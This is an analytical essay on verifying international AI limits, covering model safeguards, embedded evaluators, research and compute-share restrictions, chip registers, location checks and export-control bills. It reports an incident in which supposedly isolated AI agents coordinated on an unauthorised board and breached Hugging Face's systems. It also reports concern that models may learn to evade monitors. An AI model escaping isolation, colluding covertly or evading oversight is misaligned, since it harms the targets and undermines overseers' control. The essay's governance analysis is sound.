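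### Holding a finished model below its full ability

A state might accept a cap on the systems people use while allowing developers to keep stronger ones. The simplest method is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and to filter its inputs and outputs. The model still has the underlying ability, and users sometimes find wording that gets past these safeguards. Before releasing the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI found that they had become worse at resisting such attempts and adjusted what the models refuse.

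Refusals also obstruct lawful work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, even in work unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action, but when software calls the model directly, the task stops.

Developers can instead divide users into tiers. OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest hacking abilities for selected users. Anthropic has offered the same underlying model in a public version, Claude Fable 5, and a restricted one, Claude Mythos 5. Tiers let security professionals use abilities that would be dangerous if everyone had them. They are much less useful between rival states, because a foreign government can test the public version but cannot see who has the restricted one, and those users could well include the developer's own government.

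A third method is to remove dangerous knowledge, either by leaving it out of the training data or by training the finished model to forget it. Unlike a refusal, this reduces what the model can do, but it may also remove facts that a vaccine researcher needs. A model with web access might find the missing material again, so testers would have to test it with its tools enabled.

Once a developer publishes the weights, most of these limits stop working. Filters and access tiers run on the developer's servers, so they don't apply to someone running a downloaded copy elsewhere. Refusals are part of the weights, but that person can train them away. The only limit that reliably remains is the lack of an ability the model never had, so OpenAI ran the right kind of test when it tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous. Even a good result can become outdated as retraining methods improve.

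For now, open models lag well behind the best closed ones. In November 2026, Mowshowitz noted a very large gap on one widely used index and said that no open model was in the class of Anthropic's Fable. An ability cap near the level of today's closed models could therefore still prevent the open release of models that capable. A much lower cap would come too late to stop the release of open models that already exceed it.

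### Watching systems in use

Testing a model before release reveals little about how its developer uses it internally. OpenAI's perplexity record includes an unreleased model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, so the public product is a poor guide to the strongest system in operation. METR argues that outsiders cannot tell from ordinary pre-release testing whether a model has simply become better at avoiding monitors. They would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

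Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with continuing access to its models, logs and staff. Under a treaty, they could follow training as it happened, repeat tests when engineers added a tool, and compare the version in use with the version that inspectors had approved. Proving which model is running is a separate technical problem, however. By early December 2026, OpenAI had agreed to what Mowshowitz calls "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. To be of much use in a treaty, the evaluators' access would have to cover unreleased models and continue even if they disagreed with the company.

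Incident reports are an easier source of evidence to obtain. OpenAI told METR about cases of GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving during internal use, and METR took this as a reassuring sign that the company could catch serious problems. But METR also said that it might worry more if later models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An inspector could not treat a year without reports as proof that there had been no incidents, because an operator can only report the incidents it notices.

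In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. These agents ran on another unreleased model, not Astra. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

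An inspector who relied on OpenAI's declared set-up would have recorded those agents as isolated, and OpenAI would not have been lying, since it apparently did not know otherwise. AISI made a smaller mistake of the same kind with Zero Energy. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error started the models further inside the simulated network than the researchers intended, although AISI kept the internet off throughout.

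The controls that OpenAI tightened for Astra also included isolated environments and restricted network access. Under a treaty, inspectors would need to test such barriers themselves before a dangerous experiment began, and record network traffic on equipment that neither the developer nor its agents could alter.

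## Limiting research and its share of computing power

Caps on training, speed and tested ability apply to a model or to the chips that run it. They do not stop researchers from finding methods that get more capability from a permitted run, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict the research.

If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s will do next year what takes 48 today. To give the same assurance, MIRI's limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five H100s after one year and to one after two and a half. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests that the yearly gain may be tenfold or more once post-training and inference are included. At tenfold, the limit would reach one chip in about 14 months. Home computers would eventually be powerful enough to pose the same risk. Scher and colleagues doubt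 that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

Sudden gains are a bigger worry, because a new way of using inference or fine-tuning could make permitted models much more capable before the treaty's governing body had time to react. Better methods of training across scattered sites would let small facilities together do the work of a large one. An approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might need so little computation that counting chips would no longer help.

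### What MIRI would restrict

*Article VIII* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft lists five kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use
- training methods that are distributed over many sites or suited to consumer hardware
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
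- advances in making AI chips or their components
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

These categories are broad. An engineer who found a way to train a chatbot to use half the electricity per answer would be doing restricted research, even if the answers were no better.

A research division in the treaty's new agency would class restricted research as either controlled or banned. States must monitor controlled research and open it to the division. They must prevent banned research, and may not fund, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. The article gives no test for deciding which class a project belongs in. It leaves that decision to the division, which also answers researchers' questions about the boundary and can propose changes to the categories. Until the division rules, a student with an idea for a cheaper way to train models could not tell from the treaty whether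 to report the idea or drop it.

Scher and colleagues think limits on research are enforceable because few people can do the work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Intelligence services would look for secret projects, inspectors would interview researchers, and whistleblower programmes would encourage insiders to come forward. Inspectors of approved training runs would also look for methods not on the approved list, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of restricted research.

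That last check is the most concrete, but it misses anything below 10²² FLOP, for which developers need no approval. Barnett's finding that caps on computation would do little to slow innovation suggests that much useful research could be done below that threshold. Interviews depend on people doing the research. The Institute for Progress cites a simple forecast by METR in which AI carries out over 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. As a laboratory approaches that level of automation, fewer of its employees could tell an inspector anything, and a government that wants to cheat can coach those who remain.

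### Objections to restricting research

A ban on teaching and publishing restricts speech, and American courts have never settled how far such a ban may go. The nearest precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it. In 1979 the US government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment.

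Scher and colleagues reply that the restriction is necessary, though they do not welcome it. They point out that states already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. They hope the rule will do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be fairly broad within the field. The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because governments controlled most of that research from the start, whereas companies, universities and hobbyists all work on AI methods.

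They also concede that a state could abuse a system for tracking researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards.

Vague boundaries are a problem, as MIRI partly acknowledges. In a note to *Article VIII*, it observes that AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016 that played the board game Go, doesn't fit neatly into today's stages of pre-training, post-training and inference. A definition based on those stages could miss a future system like it. MIRI would therefore let the agency revise the wording. This would keep the rule up to date, but a researcher's lawful project could become unlawful while it was under way.

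A treaty also cannot recall knowledge that is already public. MIRI mostly doesn't propose to, since the approved list lets developers keep using accepted methods in monitored runs. Scher and colleagues propose acting before more dangerous methods appear, and they admit that new methods could weaken the agreement. Once somebody has published a way to train a dangerous model on a few chips, banning further publication will not help much.

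### Dean and Larsen's disclosures

A milder approach leaves researchers free to study what they like but limits the computing power they get. It is part of a wider discussion of "pacing", the deliberate slowing of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out a four-step procedure.

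Each company would first log everything its AI chips do. The entry for a research job would record the job's owner, the chips it used, the time, the code and data, and any AI agent that started it. The entry for customer use of a model would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text will later be used for training. The company would also keep the transcript, unless it had promised the customer not to.

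The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and use AI and its own staff to sort the workloads. Work counts as "capabilities" research if it makes AI more capable at all, even if it also makes AI safer. That includes experimenting on algorithms, preparing data, training better models, and any internal use of AI for those purposes. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware stood idle.

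Next, the company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classed as non-capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Dean and Larsen want the company to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the safety plan required by California's SB 53 and moving to something like financial filings. Finally, an independent auditor would verify the disclosure.

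Disclosure alone slows nothing, so the companies would also shift computing power away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen give this example:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers, other than that traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
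| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The starting figures are plausible. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* cites a Financial Times report that only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing power serves paying customers, with the rest going to research and training. Anthropic has already reported how it allocates its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), and said it planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

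In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds ever more capable AI, by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable system, possibly MIRI's agreement.

If a treaty limits only the share of computing power that a company uses for research, the company can still increase the amount by acquiring more computing power. A company that cut capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing power would be back at the original amount once it had 3.3 times as much computing power. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* avoids this by recommending a hard cap on the total computing power that companies use for research and development.

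### Testing the 6 per cent claim

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which companies would have strong reasons to evade. They argue that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This estimate rests on argument rather than a trial, and its significance depends on what the 6 per cent refers to. If it means 6 per cent of all computing power, a company that reports using 20 per cent for capabilities research might be using 26, which is 30 per cent more than it declares. A company that reports 15 per cent under a 15 per cent cap might be using 21, which is 40 per cent over the limit. If it means 6 per cent of the reported share, the true figure behind a reported 20 would be at most about 21, and the error would matter little.

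On either reading, the log has to cover all the chips. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about computing power outside the company's own records, partly because a company can end up relying on it without anyone intending to deceive. For example, another firm could generate training data and sell it back. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that unmonitored computing power is a way around almost any limit on what goes into AI research. Even a rule that companies wait before using a new model internally would need the same disclosures, since a company could run the model early on unmonitored chips.

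Disputes over classification are the other main threat to the estimate, and better record-keeping does not remove them. In the example, non-capabilities research grows from 4 to 11 per cent of the total. Suppose the auditor disputes half of that, perhaps because experiments on whether a model follows its instructions also show how to make it more useful. The capabilities share is then 20 per cent if the company is right and 25.5 per cent if the auditor is, so the dispute could use up nearly all of a 6-point margin. If the auditor disputes all of it, the upper figure is 31 per cent. The limit therefore enlarges the category that is easiest to argue about, and gives companies a reason to classify more of their work under it.

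Random sampling would catch crude relabelling. If a company mislabelled a tenth of its non-capabilities computing, a sample of 30 projects would have only about a 4 per cent chance of missing every case (0.9³⁰ = 0.042). But reviewers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project, and Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They think the exact wording matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt share to make large gains in capability.

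Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count work as capabilities research unless it is clearly something else. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. A strict rule makes the reported share more reliable, but safety research misclassified as capabilities research must then compete with it for the same 20 per cent.

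The AI Futures Project had proposed a way to avoid much of the argument. Companies would devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to outside customers and 25 per cent to safety research, and would publish the code and results of the safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and hand the benefits to its competitors. However, companies might keep their best code out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their strongest models. The idea also conflicts with MIRI's, because it relies on publishing results that *Article VIII* might forbid anyone to publish.

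### The Institute for Progress's threshold

The August 2026 plan from the Institute for Progress would restrict nothing until automated AI research became dangerous. As Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise it in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the plan would set thresholds at which such research is likely to pose severe risks, and give any company that exceeds one incentives to move resources into safer uses. These include safety research, protection against cyberattacks and pandemics, and wider use of existing AI.

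The plan leaves the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to set the thresholds. The Institute offers some illustrations. A threshold could be a set rate of improvement from one model to the next, an AI's discovery of an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system, or an incident in which a misaligned AI caused a certain amount of harm. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a shift in resources.

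The case for waiting is that nobody knows whether automated research will speed up progress much. The Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos models fell on a new, steeper trend in the company's own tests, while Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration as of August 2026. People who expect no acceleration can accept a threshold because they don't think anyone will cross it, and it gives those who expect a dangerous acceleration a plan in advance. Meanwhile, the public keeps the benefits of faster research.

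The threshold may come too late, and one based on harm is crossed only after the harm has happened. In the worst scenarios the Institute considers, advances as large as Claude Mythos could arrive every week or even every day, leaving officials little time to deliberate. This is partly why the Institute wants governments to prepare now, but preparation would not make the response automatic. Dean and Larsen's limit avoids the delay but slows research that may turn out to be harmless.

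### Treaty or domestic law

MIRI's rule is the only one of the three written as treaty text, and parts of it could work between rival states. Inspectors at an approved training run can compare its code with a list of permitted methods, and they can physically examine a more advanced chip once it is in use. The bans on small experiments, teaching and publishing are much weaker between states, because each side would depend on interviews with people who live under the other's government. In the United States, these bans would probably also face a constitutional challenge.

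Dean and Larsen's limit suits domestic law better than a treaty. A government can punish a company for a false filing and protect an employee who exposes it, but no court has comparable authority over two rival states. Holding both countries to the same percentage would also preserve the gap between them. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so if each devoted 20 per cent to capabilities research, the United States would still do ten times as much of it. China would have good reason to demand a limit on the absolute amount of computing power used for this research instead.

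*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only totals, such as the split between training and inference, may also be too weak between rivals. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if one side treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, and recommends an agreed procedure for investigating suspicious results. Arguments over what counts as safety research would add many more cases to investigate.

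A treaty might still use a cruder rule that lets certain facilities run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors would then have to identify what the chips were doing, but not why. The Institute for Progress includes such a rule among the mock agreements it wants engineers to practise verifying. It warns that a rule allowing reinforcement learning only if the aim was to make AI safer may be impossible to verify, even in principle.

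The Institute's own plan would also work mainly through domestic law. The Institute thinks a government may be able to enforce limits at home today by threatening legal action, whereas a reliable international agreement would currently need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. For now, it proposes that the United States and China use the dialogue they began in September 2026 to draw up common guidelines and discuss verification. A treaty could later use one of the plan's thresholds to trigger joint limits, but the two governments would first have to agree on who measures it.

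Domestic limits can work only for a limited time. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American models and methods, so a slower United States would also slow China. But the AI Futures Project thinks that domestic limits could gain at most about a year if China did not follow, compared with years or even decades for an international agreement.

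## Finding and tracking the chips

Every limit on training, running speed or research depends on a complete list of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under monitoring. They divide the work into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips within the rules
- bringing new chips under monitoring
- finding hidden capacity, meaning AI chips outside the monitored facilities.

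They conclude that as a cap is lowered, searching for hidden capacity is the first method to fail. Policing monitored chips and tracking new ones become more expensive, since more owners could break the agreement, but both methods still work. Inspectors in a monitored facility can check each chip and cut the power if they have to, and factories can count every chip they ship. A hidden site gets harder to find as it gets smaller, because it gives off less heat, draws less electricity, employs fewer people and resembles more ordinary buildings.

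The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus most on policing monitored chips. But if nobody can find hidden sites, even perfect checks in declared facilities cover only the chips a state has chosen to show. Their study covers specialised AI chips, not gaming cards, and considers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal and commercial obstacles, which could defeat a treaty sooner.

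### From lithography machine to data centre

New chips are the easiest to count, because a handful of companies control their production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC uses these machines to make almost all the world's advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, and Koopmanschap and Barten know of no alternative of comparable scale. After testing, the chip goes into a server, which a customer buys and installs.

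Inspectors can compare the count at one stage with the count at the next. For example, if a hypothetical chip uses eight memory stacks and memory makers have sold eight million stacks for it, about a million chips should exist, minus those that failed in manufacture. If the factory can document 50,000 failures and owners have registered 900,000 chips, inspectors still have 50,000 to find.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's system, monitors follow each chip from the factory to a controlled facility. States refuse by default to transfer chips or chipmaking equipment outside the system, and they halt production at any factory that monitors cannot track. As a last resort, states could stop making the chips altogether, which is feasible because few plants make them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough today, since a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build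 in secret. If the cap fell far enough for simpler chips to matter, a secret factory would become more feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

The concentration also creates a diplomatic problem, because most of the chips come from Taiwan. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's three-way arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the United States as a precedent. Taiwan admits the agency's inspectors even though it is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a chip treaty could copy this arrangement. Counting chips at TSMC would still miss any that China makes for itself, so China would also have to open its own factories to inspectors.

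### What a register would record

Article V of Scher and colleagues' agreement gives states 120 days to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and to submit a register of the chips. Each entry lists the chips' location, type, quantity and any serial numbers, and describes how the chips connect to one another. States must update the register at least every 90 days.

Before a chip can be moved, its owner's government must give at least 14 days' notice and the treaty's technical body must approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch the transfer. If the chip crosses a border, both governments must agree with that body on the route, custody and receipt. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until somebody certifies their destruction, so an owner cannot remove chips from the register just by reporting them as scrap.

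Arms control treaties have used such inventories for a century. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and tonnage, and the START I treaty of 1991 had a classified annex on the locations of strategic weapons. But START I limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers, while a chip register would have to cover millions of chips, each small enough for a person to carry.

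### Checking where a chip is

A chip register is reliable only if its entries are checked. Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to confirm that a chip is where its owner says. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. Inspections could start immediately, but the host country has to let the inspectors in. Alternatively, the chip can prove its location remotely by responding to requests from servers around the world.

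A remote check works because no signal travels faster than light:

d ≤ c × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light (300,000 kilometres a second), and t is the time between the request and the reply. If a server in Singapore receives a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out Shanghai. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because networks also cause delays. The method shows only roughly where a chip is, which may suit a government that does not want to reveal the exact sites of its data centres.

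The chip signs each reply with a secret cryptographic key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting this key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. They expect that remote checks will need hardware with better protection against tampering, either new chips or an extra processor beside each old one.

Nvidia already sells chips with a commercial tool of this general kind. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The stated purpose is to combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat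 GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half of one per cent of the world's leading AI chips. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that only the two newest generations of chip can prove their identity cryptographically. The H100 is from an older generation. The data go to a service that Nvidia runs, for use in American audits. China, which summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected back doors, would hardly accept that arrangement under a treaty, so the data would have to go to a body that both sides controlled.

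### The chips that already exist

Tracking only new chips would miss those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which estimated that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are listed under China, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

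Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI also catalogued large data centres from permits, company documents and satellite images, and the sites it found house about 15 per cent of the total, or three million chips. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. Under a treaty, most information would instead come from compulsory declarations, and investigators would search for whatever the declarations left out.

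A thousand H100s, however, can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. If a million missing chips were all as fast as H100s, they could form a thousand groups of that size. Even a register that listed 99.99 per cent of the 20.2 million chips would omit about 2,000, enough for two such groups.

Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. A fixed cap strengthens their argument. A company competing to build the best model has to replace its chips every few years, but an H100 will do its part of a 10²⁴ FLOP run as quickly in 2030 as it does today, and better training methods will let that run produce a more capable model. Scher and colleagues also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each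 assume the other was holding chips back.

### Satellites, power meters and informants

Analysts find data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and turns nearly all of it into heat, so it typically needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s is harder to spot because it can use the sort of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

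The 10 MW limit comes from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that the limit rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also involved sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

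Electricity records can also help locate data centres, whose demand stays high around the clock, while most commercial buildings use less power at night. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have high demand day and night, so the pattern alone doesn't identify a data centre. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to investigate. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, but millions of ordinary businesses have similar demand at that level. A foreign inspector also needs the local utility to hand over its records.

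Other methods work best once investigators suspect a site. Aircraft can take closer and more oblique pictures than satellites, but a government can bar them from its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, even when the equipment is underground, if somebody can place them nearby. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little, because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the facility.

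Paper records and people can reveal sites that have no visible signs. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so their suppliers may hold evidence of an undeclared site. They also suggest checking a declared data centre against its design, as IAEA inspectors do with nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms full of chips. Builders, engineers and accountants may know about a secret project, and a treaty can protect and reward those who report it.

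### What a low cap requires

A thousand H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a month while drawing about 1 MW, a tenth of the power drawn by the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. If the site escaped notice for a year, it could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 13 times the 10²⁴ FLOP cap.

A site just under the satellite detection limit, with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, or 1.3 × 10²⁶ in a year. Even without deliberate concealment, satellites alone could therefore rule out a secret year-long run only above that level, which is about 130 times MIRI's cap and higher than the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

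Better training methods widen the gap. If the cap has to fall by two-thirds each year to keep pace with them, a month-long run at the cap needs about 330 H100s after one year and 110 after two. Those 110 chips would draw about a tenth of a megawatt.

A treaty with a cap this low would therefore depend mainly on sales records, factory counts and informants, with satellites as a check against very large violations. Combining sources helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose, using invented figures, that purchase records had a 70 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site and informants had a 50 per cent chance. If the two were independent, the chance of both missing it would be 15 per cent (0.3 × 0.5). They may not be independent, because a state that disguises its purchases carefully will probably choose its staff carefully too. Small sites also have fewer employees who could become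 informants.

Future chips are easier to track than existing ones. If tracking begins at the factory and works, hidden capacity can come only from chips made before the treaty began, and investigators have to search for those only once. This is a strong argument for recording serial numbers and buyers now, whether or not a treaty follows, because sales records are much harder to reconstruct later.

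### Training over several sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could evade rules that apply only to large clusters by spreading a training run over many small sites. Rahman recommends whistleblower programmes, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft relies on a cluster limit, and proposes amending the draft.

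Mueller, the most pessimistic sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper itself warns that if distributed training keeps improving, outsiders may no longer be able to physically detect the largest training runs within a decade.

Both warnings apply more to searching for buildings than to counting chips. A satellite may miss ten sites with 100 chips each, but a factory still made those 1,000 chips and somebody still bought them. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of hunting for secret data centres. However, Scher and colleagues' register covers only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor the sale and grouping of other chips, but need not list them. A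 register of every AI chip would close this gap, but it would need many more entries and intrude more on small businesses and universities.

Baker and colleagues accept that if training on thousands of ordinary consumer devices ever worked well, it would undermine their proposed checks on AI chips.

### Smuggling

American export controls already try to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Tracking tends to fail after the first sale, when somebody diverts chips that were lawfully sold. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. On 23 November 2026, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other South-East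 Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries' data centres. The chips don't move, so a location check doesn't detect this. Commerce issued an interim rule on such remote access on 16 November. Renting would matter less under a treaty, because a training cap would apply to the data centre whoever the customer is, as long as the host country has joined.

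### The Chip Security Act and related bills

Congress is considering rules that would make some tracking compulsory. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then tried to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence authorisation act. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Senate version contained all three chip bills (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

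Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last lawmaker to approve including the bills in the final text. That made passage likely but not certain, since in early December Congress still had to vote on the final act and none of the bills was law. A year earlier, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure from the same annual legislation.

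| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad; make chipmakers report suspected diversion | Approved for the final defence act |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more control over chip exports; block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China | Approved for the final defence act |
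| Match Act | Press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment to China | Approved for the final defence act |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips from abroad | Not among the three approved |

The descriptions come partly from The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Details have changed between drafts. For example, Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised version with a permanent ban.

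A 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act from the House Rules Committee accepted three kinds of location check: periodic on-site audits, certificates from an American company that all its chips were accounted for, or signals from the chip itself. A certificate is much weaker evidence than a signal or a visit. Legis1 says the Commerce Department would have 180 days after the law passed to impose the first requirements.

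In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision two and a half weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence abroad gives his account some support.

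The bill might also create something close to a national register. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the Commerce Department could keep a record of each covered chip's current location and end user. But the bill covers exports, so the record would leave out chips that stay in the United States. A treaty register would have to include those chips, and Chinese inspectors would have to be able to check them.

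## Checking what declared chips are doing

A complete register would give inspectors the chips' locations, but not what they compute. The operator of a declared facility has to show that its chips only serve users or run approved training, without handing over model weights, training data or customers' conversations, since the inspectors may work for a rival government. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* offers the realistic standard that inspectors should be very likely to catch any evasion large enough to matter, and that their equipment should not make the facility easier to spy on.

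The hard part is checking that the chips are doing nothing beyond their declared work. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job, outsiders confirm the entries, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a banned run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If outsiders confirm 95 per cent of them, the remaining 12,000 equal 500 chips running all day. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two months. For the run to take a year, outsiders would have to account for all but 80 of the chips, or 99.2 per cent of the site.

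### Article VII and its fallback

Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft obliges states to accept continuous on-site verification of all chip use in declared clusters. The treaty agency's technical staff choose the methods, which may include:

- inspectors on site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chips, including ones that engineers add later
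- the operator's declarations of what the chips are running
- rerunning declared work at the agency's own facility.

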